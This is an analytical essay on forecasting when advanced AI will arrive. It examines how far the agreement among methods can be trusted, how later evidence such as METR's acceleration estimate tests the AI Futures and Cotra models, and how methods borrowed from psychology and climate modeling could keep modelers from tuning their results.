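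| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same equations and have seen much the same evidence, but their medians are 26 months apart. Part of the gap comes from the adjustments they made after running the model. Even so, the gap suggests that a forecaster's general judgment affects the date in ways that comparing three methods can't reveal when one person supplies the inputs to all three.

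### How much three correlated estimates add

Statisticians describe this problem with the variance of an average. Suppose there are n estimates, each with an error of standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² from the separate errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

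If three methods' dates are each typically off by 24 months, the error in their average depends on ρ, the correlation between the methods' errors. When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and averaging cuts the variance to a third, which reduces the typical error to about 14 months. When they are perfectly correlated, ρ is one and the typical error stays at 24 months, so the extra estimates add nothing.

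| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average of three | Equivalent number of independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 months | 3 |
| 0.5 | 19.6 months | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 22.3 months | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 23.2 months | 1.07 |
| 1 | 24 months | 1 |

Nobody has measured how correlated these methods' errors are, but because the methods share a forecaster and a surrounding model, a correlation of 0.8 seems more plausible than zero. At 0.8, even adding an unlimited number of methods of the same kind would only reduce the typical error to 21.5 months.

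Each date's error has a part that all three methods share and a part of its own. The shared part cancels when we compare the dates with each other, so a close match is evidence only that the separate parts are small. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, each separate part is typically 10.7 months and the shared part 21.5. The shared part would typically be that large even if the three dates fell within a few months of each other.

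The AI Futures Model mixes the three methods' distributions according to the forecaster's weights, as Cotra did with her anchors, rather than averaging their dates. Agreement therefore doesn't automatically make the combined forecast more certain than each method on its own. Kokotajlo added the extra confidence himself. He added only a little, and the formula supports a small increase, since going from 24 months to 22.3 narrows the range by about 7%. A reader who treated the three methods as independent would narrow it by more than 40%.

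Within three months, new evidence may have exposed an error that the agreement had not revealed. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three forecasters' models, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. Because the uplift method had about half the weight in his mixture, it can't have given such a speedup more than about an 8% chance. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October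 2026*, 2026). If the estimate is right, even the uplift method, which the forecasters trusted most, had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

### What the agreement still rules out

If each of the three methods had been equally likely to give any date in a ten-year period, independently of the others, the chance of all three dates falling within a single year would have been about 3%. So their agreement is good evidence that Kokotajlo's inputs were not unrelated guesses. It is much weaker evidence that the date is right, because a shared bias toward early dates would also have made the results agree.

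The uplift method also answers the objection that the early date depended entirely on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, because it doesn't use that input. Kwa of METR had found that changing that input could delay the Automated Coder to 2049. For the simple uplift model to give 2049 with Kokotajlo's other inputs, uplift minus one would have to double only once every five years or so, far more slowly than in any of the surveys. Someone who expects 2049 therefore has to reject more than the superexponential curve, as Kwa's own model had already suggested.

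To find errors that the three methods share, someone outside the group has to replace the forecaster's guesses with measurements. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small step toward this. METR gave participants eight hours of working time to speed up an AI training script and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. If Opus 4.6 already gave an uplift of 1.5 on this task, Fable 5 gave about 2.7, so uplift minus one rose from 0.5 to about 1.7, more than triple. The study was a pilot on a single task, and no group worked without AI. But if METR repeated it with each new model and on more tasks, forecasters could estimate how fast uplift is growing without relying on Anthropic's staff surveys or on each other's impressions.

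## Testing the models against later facts

Later data are the strongest check on tuning, because a builder can't fit a model to data that nobody has collected yet. The forecast date is little help because it can barely be tested until advanced AI arrives or is long overdue, and even then there is only one event to test it against. If transformative AI arrived in 2035, Cotra's defenders could point out that her model gave about a 15% chance of arrival by 2036.

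A model's inputs and intermediate predictions can be proved wrong much sooner than its final forecast. Suppose two modelers, Ana and Ben, both forecast in 2026 that advanced AI will arrive in 2032, and both assume that the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP. Ana thinks advanced AI needs 10²⁹ FLOP and that effective compute grows 3.2-fold a year. Ben thinks it needs 10³² FLOP and that growth is tenfold a year. By 2028, Ana expects effective compute to have grown tenfold and Ben expects a hundredfold. If measurements show a hundredfold rise, Ana's growth rate was wrong, and correcting it in her model moves her date to 2029. Measuring growth doesn't test her estimate of the compute required, which may also be wrong.

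### What Crox had to change to get 2030

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model, in which AI helps speed up its own development, with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Astral Codex Ten reports the result that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had assumed. (Epoch AI's figure for physical computation alone is also 3.6-fold, so the two are easy to confuse.) Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and chip prices, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their main error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. That accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

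Crox's own figures differed slightly, with real growth at about 12-fold a year and growth in the web version of Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold. On those figures, algorithms account for only a little over half of the shortfall, because the web version also had physical computation growing about half as fast as it really did.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers as inputs. But Crox needed more than those numbers to get that result.

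| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP by guessing that the AIs of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He admitted that this figure was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. He kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He then assumed that growth would slow from 2025 onward and built three scenarios, which reached full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The 2030 date is the mean of the three.

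Measured growth rates brought the date forward by five or six years, and a judgment about present-day automation brought it forward by about as much again. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's approach was sound but one bad input ruined it, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. That explanation is too generous for Davidson's model, because the judgment about automation moved its date about as much as the measured growth rates did.

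### Did one input ruin Cotra's date?

Alexander's reading works better for Cotra's own model. Her medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 reaches that requirement in late 2031. But Cotra also capped algorithmic progress for this anchor at a thousandfold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach the cap in 2026, after which only physical computation grows and the date moves to late 2035. Getting a date near 2030 therefore requires removing the cap as well as correcting the rate.

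Alexander has good grounds for saying that the structure of Cotra's model held up. AI improved mostly because companies bought more computation, better methods roughly multiplied the effect of that computation, and the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Many of Cotra's critics doubted these predictions in 2020.

Alexander's evidence for the requirement is that the anchors fit how far AI subjectively seems to have left to go, and that a corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". But the forecasters behind those vibes have seen Epoch AI's data too, and several of them started from Cotra's model. Critics already complain that these models agree with dates people find plausible, so that agreement can't be used to test the requirement.

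Some of the anchors can now be tested. At the measured rates, effective compute will be about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms by the end of 2026. That is about fifty times the median of the lifetime anchor, so this anchor looks too low, though Cotra gave it only a 5% weight. Alexander considers the shortest horizons ruled out as well, because AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience a training example has to contain, with METR's measure of how long a task a finished AI can complete. At the end of 2026, effective compute would still be about a twentieth of the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP, which it would not reach until spring 2028.

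The corrected date confirms nostalgebraist's suspicion that a judged input had a large effect on the original date, but it doesn't show that Cotra's judgment caused most of the error. Her best data, on programs that classify photographs, implied that algorithms improved about 1.7-fold a year, and she lowered this to about 1.3-fold. The real rate was threefold, so using the data unchanged would have removed less than a third of the error. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent rate varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and classifying photographs was an easy one. A modeler who had copied the best available number would also have forecast a date that was too late, which counts against tuning as the main explanation.

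Cotra's model also deserves some credit for being easy to correct one input at a time, which is impossible with a forecast that consists only of a date. She listed algorithmic progress as a separate input and said how little she knew about it, so Hobbhahn could replace her estimate in 2022 and Epoch AI could measure the progress afterward.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of quantitative predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the ones for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

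| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central run of the April 2025 model, at the scenario's speed | 1.04 times the pace |
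| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| AI's uplift to software research | Rising from the forecasters' early-2025 estimate | Behind pace |

Their overall figure, 65% at first and 75% after more results came in, depends on how they combined the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category, which stops a group of similar predictions from dominating the result. The choice affects the forecast, since the scenario's full coding automation would arrive in about May 2027 at a pace of 84% and in about April 2028 at 58%.

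They also had to choose which curve to grade. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central run but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the *AI 2027* website. The central run is the right comparison for judging the model.

The blog Second Thoughts objected to the 65% figure for a different reason. Uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario implied, and the overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. The objection is serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that uplift scored badly mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, which meant the scenario's starting figure had been too high. One of the scenario's writers replied to Second Thoughts that company revenue, at least, had since overtaken the prediction.

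Builders who grade their own forecasts have some of the same room for judgment they had when building them, so outside scores are useful. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with other forecasts from the same period. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. By Todd's account, events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, so the scenario was too fast but still one of the more accurate forecasts.

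Most of this tests the forecasters more than their timelines model. Nobody derived the scenario's revenue or valuation figures from the time-horizon curve, and Kokotajlo chose the scenario's date before the model existed. An accurate revenue forecast is a reason to trust the group's general judgment about AI, but it is only weak evidence that superexponential growth was the right assumption.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

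In November 2026, a METR estimate conflicted with the AI Futures Model. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AIs on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

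The main public evidence is a single index, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR put the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that the ratio was lower because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

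For the rest, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR reports that its stated aim was to avoid helping rival developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and the evidence that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. They also include METR's reasons for thinking that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR presents as a guess. METR thinks other factors also contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

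Anthropic's statements give METR's estimate some support. In an August report, the company acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

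Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, taking 80% of the increase reproduces this figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7). Other figures within METR's range give quite different speedups.

| Overall pace compared with before | AI causes half of the excess | AI causes 80% of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
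| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 below 4%, but we can only be as sure that the model failed as we are of METR's estimate. If the figure for all developers is more accurate, AI's contribution is about 1.3, which would be much less surprising under the model.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

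A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She now works at METR but took no part in the study.) Effective compute is the product of training computation and algorithmic progress. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be going about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be the whole cause. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers, and if the two matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labor. She estimates an uplift of about 10, with wide uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported 12.

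Forecasters had been assuming a much smaller uplift to labor than the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff were reporting. In May 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true uplift at around 1.6, and that the AI Futures team had a similar estimate. By Cotra's square-root rule, an uplift of 1.6 speeds up algorithmic progress by about a quarter and overall progress by just over a tenth.

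In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed position. Tadepalli's best objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in the computation Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experimental computation had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model suggests that this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else, including AI.

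Tadepalli also finds the staff polls implausible. An uplift of 7, which is less than Anthropic's staff reported, would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AIs. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers, and the survey leaves out that uplift. The polls and the survey could also both be roughly accurate if Anthropic gets more out of AI than OpenAI does, though a gap that large would need explaining. The objection about experiments is harder to answer from what METR was able to publish.

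### Conditioning on a surprise

Five days after METR's report appeared, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a leading company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, and the forecasters checked it with several calculations.

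| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

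All five rely on data from Anthropic, directly or through METR, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

The forecasters got the February date by conditioning. They kept the AI Futures Model and the probabilities they had already given its inputs, and discarded every simulated run in which AI had not sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November. Tuning would have meant choosing new inputs until the model gave a date in 2027. Fewer than 40 in 1,000 runs of Kokotajlo's August model would have reached the 1.7-fold speedup by November.

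Conditioning gives forecasters much less room to steer their results. They had published their inputs before METR had a result, and they could hardly have chosen them to produce February 2027 under a condition they considered very unlikely. By contrast, Kokotajlo chose both the direction and the size of the change when he cut the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, which the AI Futures Project reported in April.

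The forecasters still had to decide which observations to use. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs that match the November figure. They reported this although it weakened the case for a very early date. Someone could steer the result by conditioning only on the observations that support the date they want.

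They also had to decide how much to trust METR's figure. Filtering on the speedup means treating it as a fact. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if the true speedup were 1.7 or more, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% probability of a speedup that large should then raise it to only 20% after seeing METR's report.

The forecasters mostly believed METR instead, so they no longer fully trusted their August probabilities. But the filtered date depends on those probabilities, because they determine which kinds of run are common among those that survive the filter. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in August that the model was sound, and would have given the speedup a 40% chance if it was unsound. Once she accepts that the speedup happened, her confidence in the model should fall to 29%, which gives her less reason to believe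 the filtered date.

The surviving runs may also have reached the right speedup in the wrong way. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The two are compatible, since such contributions require more than taste, but they don't obviously match. The straight-line calculation usually assumes less taste in September and leaves out further automation, and it gives a date five to seven months later.

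If METR is right, the filtered model is good evidence that the August dates were too late, because a faster start brings the later milestones forward in almost any model where AI's help compounds. The filtered model gives little support for February in particular, since that result depends on the details of a few unusual runs.

### Why the model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the inputs and the equations, but they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. The first possible cause they list concerns coding by AIs that have nearly reached the Automated Coder milestone. Whether the error is in the inputs or the equations matters for the February date, because conditioning can correct inputs that were set too low by selecting runs with higher values, but a mistake in an equation remains in every surviving run.

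There is some reason to doubt the models' equations. Crox's central scenario, built on Davidson's model, had AI progress barely speeding up in 2026 and 2027 and taking off only in 2028, once AI could do more than 80% of AI research. His date of 2030 matched opinion in early 2026, but if METR is right, his prediction of little speedup before 2028 has already failed. In such models, the tasks left to people limit overall progress until AI can do nearly everything. In Kwa's simpler model, AI must do 90% of the research to increase labor tenfold. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about autonomous contributions. Either partial automation helps far more than these equations allow, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

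Wrong inputs could also explain much of the miss. Forecasters had cut the staff's reported uplift of 4 to less than 2, partly because METR had earlier found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. If Cotra's figure of 10 is anywhere near right, they cut it too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people should have made many of these updates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. On that view, METR's report gave people new evidence less about AI than about how far to trust the companies. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

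Tadepalli complains that people's updates have been suspiciously one-sided, and points to evidence against the new forecasts. Google DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, but its latest public models have caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research now largely determined who leads, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

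## Limiting the modeler's freedom before the result is known

It took years of new data to show how far Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. A modeler can guard against tuning much sooner by limiting her own choices before she knows what date the model will produce. Psychologists, social scientists and climate modelers have worried about researchers who can reach a preferred result through their choice of methods, and a timeline modeler could borrow most of their remedies.

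### How honest choices produce a false result

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to prove the impossible claim that listening to a song can make people younger. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the other group. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

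Everything they reported was true, but they had left a lot out. They had actually tested 34 students with three songs, asked around a dozen questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten students without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference wasn't significant.

They then simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find one anyway. The rate should be 5%.

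| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or not | 12.6% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Timeline models don't test for significance, so these percentages don't apply to them. The closest equivalent is the chance that a model gives a date near the one its builder favors. Suppose a modeler expects AI in 2032 and tries ten versions of her model, each with a 10% chance of giving a date within a year of that. If the versions were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one matched her expectation. Real versions share most of their inputs, which lowers the chance. But a reader who sees only the matching version can't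 tell whether she tried others.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that a researcher who runs only one analysis still has a problem if she would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. They compare two papers on women's fertility and behavior that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest. Either choice would have seemed natural to the researchers making it, and Gelman and Loken accept that nobody was fishing for a result.

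A timeline modeler's expectations can affect how hard she looks for mistakes. Suppose her model contains two, one that makes the date three years too early and one that makes it three years too late. They cancel out, so the model gives 2035, just as it would with neither mistake. But she expected 2038, so she looks for a reason why the date is too early. She finds the first mistake, fixes it, gets 2038 and stops looking. The correction is valid, but the remaining mistake now makes the date three years too late. If she had expected 2035, she might not have checked.

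### Fixing the milestone and equations first

The usual remedy in psychology is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data. Before the first run, a timeline modeler could post the exact milestone, the equations, the source for each input and the rule for turning the model's output into a published forecast. She could also say how she will respond to new measurements, for instance by replacing her doubling time with METR's latest figure every six months.

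Kokotajlo did something like this informally when he said in December 2025 what would make him move his date earlier. But he hadn't said how far he would move it, and he had given no rule for the other input he changed, the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

Writing a plan takes perhaps a few days. The more serious drawback is that a strict plan keeps modelers from using what they learn by building the model. It would have committed the AI Futures Project to the April 2025 equations, which left out diminishing returns to software research. Simmons and colleagues responded to a similar complaint, that their rules would stop researchers from exploring, by writing that researchers should explore as long as they either report the work as exploratory or repeat it with the same design. A modeler can likewise change her equations after the first run if she publishes the date from the original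 equations next to the new one, so that readers can see how much of the forecast depends on the changes.

Preregistration gives less protection in timeline modeling than in psychology, where researchers can't predict their data, because modelers can often work out roughly what date their inputs will give. It also can't correct a bad equation. No timeline project appears to have registered its milestone and equations before running its model. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs in August 2026. In November they conditioned on new data using inputs they had already published, which is closer to what preregistration is meant to achieve.

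### Getting inputs from people who haven't seen the date

In climate economics, integrated assessment models estimate how much economic harm a ton of carbon dioxide does. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), the economist Robert Pindyck argued that modelers have so much freedom in choosing equations and inputs that they can get almost any result they want. Critics make much the same charge against AI timeline models.

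One of Pindyck's main examples is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $226 today at a rate of 1.5% a year, but only $12 at 4.5%. Pindyck also argued that drawing the inputs at random from probability distributions doesn't help, because the modeler has to make up the distributions too. The same objection applies to timeline models that run thousands of simulations on guessed ranges.

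John Weyant, who works on such models, defended them in an article published the same year. He argued that they are useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, even when nobody is sure of the assumptions. That is also a good defense of Cotra's spreadsheet, which Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo used this way, but it doesn't much help a reader decide whether to believe the 2052 estimate. Pindyck's criticism also applies more to some timeline inputs than to others. People disagree about the discount rate partly because they disagree about what we owe to future generations, and no measurement will settle that. But anyone can measure how fast training computation is growing. His criticism applies fully to inputs like the time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

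If "reasonable" depends on who is choosing, the modeler can let someone else choose. She could ask one group of specialists about growth in spending, another about algorithmic progress, and a third about the requirement. Nobody in any group could then work out the date, even if they wanted to steer it. She would have to publish the questions and commit beforehand to using the answers.

The superforecasters whose answers Hadshar put into Cotra's model were close to blinded, since they clearly had not chosen their answers to reach the date it gave. But they expected spending on the largest training runs to grow much more slowly than Cotra had projected, and it grew faster than either forecast, so they did worse than she did on that input. Blinding removes one source of error but may also keep the modeler from using her own knowledge of the subject.

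A modeler can also blind herself, as Lifland did when he tested the April model's superexponential input against his intuitions without knowing what his answers would imply. He found that his intuitions didn't fit a single value, which he might never have noticed if he had chosen the input directly. The test takes an afternoon, and modelers could do it for every input they have to guess.

### Recording every version, as well as publishing the code

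Timeline modelers are already good at publishing their work. Cotra released her spreadsheet, Davidson's model has a web version, and the AI Futures Project published its code, in which titotal found many problems. But published code shows only the version the modeler decided to keep.

Simmons and colleagues considered requiring psychologists to post their data but decided this wouldn't solve the problem. Few readers have time to download the data and rerun the analysis, and a researcher who leaves an experimental condition out of the paper can leave it out of the posted data too. They proposed instead that authors list every measure and condition in the paper itself, and report what the results would be without exclusions or adjustments. They also thought reviewers should ask authors to show that the result doesn't depend on arbitrary decisions, and should be more tolerant of untidy findings.

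A timeline modeler can keep a log of every run, with its inputs, its date and the reason for each change. Software can record everything except the reasons automatically. Suppose the log shows medians of 2044, 2041, 2036 and 2033, and the modeler then stopped making changes and published. If she had told colleagues that she expected 2033, the log would be fairly strong evidence of tuning. The same medians would be less suspicious if each change corrected an error she had listed before the first run.

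A log can't record calculations a modeler does in her head, and she may hesitate to make embarrassing early attempts public. It would also make some honest modelers look bad, since fixing real errors can move a date steadily in one direction. No timeline project appears to have published a complete log. The AI Futures Project has come closest, with tables of how each change to its model moved the date, but those tables start from a published version, so they don't cover the months in which the forecasters first settled on their inputs.

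### Holding back data

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes much larger than a cloud, so modelers have to represent clouds with simplified formulas. They can't measure some of the numbers in those formulas directly, so they adjust them until the whole model agrees with known facts, such as the Earth's average temperature and the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off. Climate scientists call this tuning, but critics of timeline models use that word for fitting a model to a belief about the answer rather than to measurements. Calibration is a less confusing word for what the climate scientists do.

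Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology described how they tune their climate model in *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012). The measurements left considerable room for choice, so they built three versions of the model with different plausible settings. Climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles, differed less between the versions than they had expected. RealClimate, a climate science blog, recommends that other groups publish alternative versions too, so that the spread among models reflects more of the real uncertainty.

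An intermediate version of the institute's next model had a sensitivity of about 7°C, and Mauritsen, Bader and colleagues report in *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2* that they didn't think such a model could match the warming already observed. They deliberately lowered the sensitivity, which is the number most people want from a climate model, to 2.77°C in the final version by changing how the model handled low clouds in the tropics. Because they disclosed this, nobody will mistake the model's agreement with past warming for an independent success. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out in *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model* (2015) that a match with past warming isn't a purely empirical result, because modelers know the right answer in advance. Frédéric Hourdin and colleagues recommended this kind of openness across the field in *The Art and Science of Climate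 Model Tuning* (2017).

Many scientists conclude that data used to calibrate a model can't also count as evidence for it. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued that the same data can properly do both, because calibration and confirmation both involve comparing how probable different hypotheses make the data.

For example, suppose two rival models each have ten settings that all seemed equally plausible before anyone looked at the data. Five of the first model's settings match the data, but only one of the second's does. After calibration both models fit perfectly, but the data favor the first by five to one because it was five times as likely to fit before anyone adjusted it.

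The argument is sound, but it requires the modeler to count honestly how many settings seemed plausible beforehand. Once she has found the setting that works, she will be tempted to say it was always the obvious one. If she can't reconstruct what she would have thought, she can fit the model to part of the data and check it against the rest, which is a cruder but safer test.

For a timeline model, this could mean fitting a curve to time horizons up to the end of 2024 and predicting those of 2025. With so few measurements, holding some back makes the fit less precise. Titotal had eleven, and holding back three would have left eight for fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters. A test over a short period may also fail to distinguish curves that diverge only later. The exponential and superexponential curves in the earlier example, which pass through the same five points, differ by less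 than 1% at 24 months but almost eightfold at 48 months.

A modeler who lived through 2025 also knows that time horizons grew quickly that year and may choose her curve accordingly, even if she leaves the 2025 figures out of the fit. Only measurements that don't exist yet avoid this problem. No timeline project appears to have set data aside before fitting its model. Titotal's backward test of the April model came after publication, and Kwa thought testing his own model on earlier data probably wasn't feasible.

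### Giving several teams the same brief

These procedures restrict what one modeler can do, but they don't show how much the date would have differed if someone else had built the model. Social scientists have studied this kind of variation by giving many teams the same data and question.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, recruited 29 teams to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams had the same records of 2,053 players and could comment on one another's methods before submitting a final analysis. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, relative to light-skinned ones, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables,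 and their prior beliefs didn't readily explain their results.

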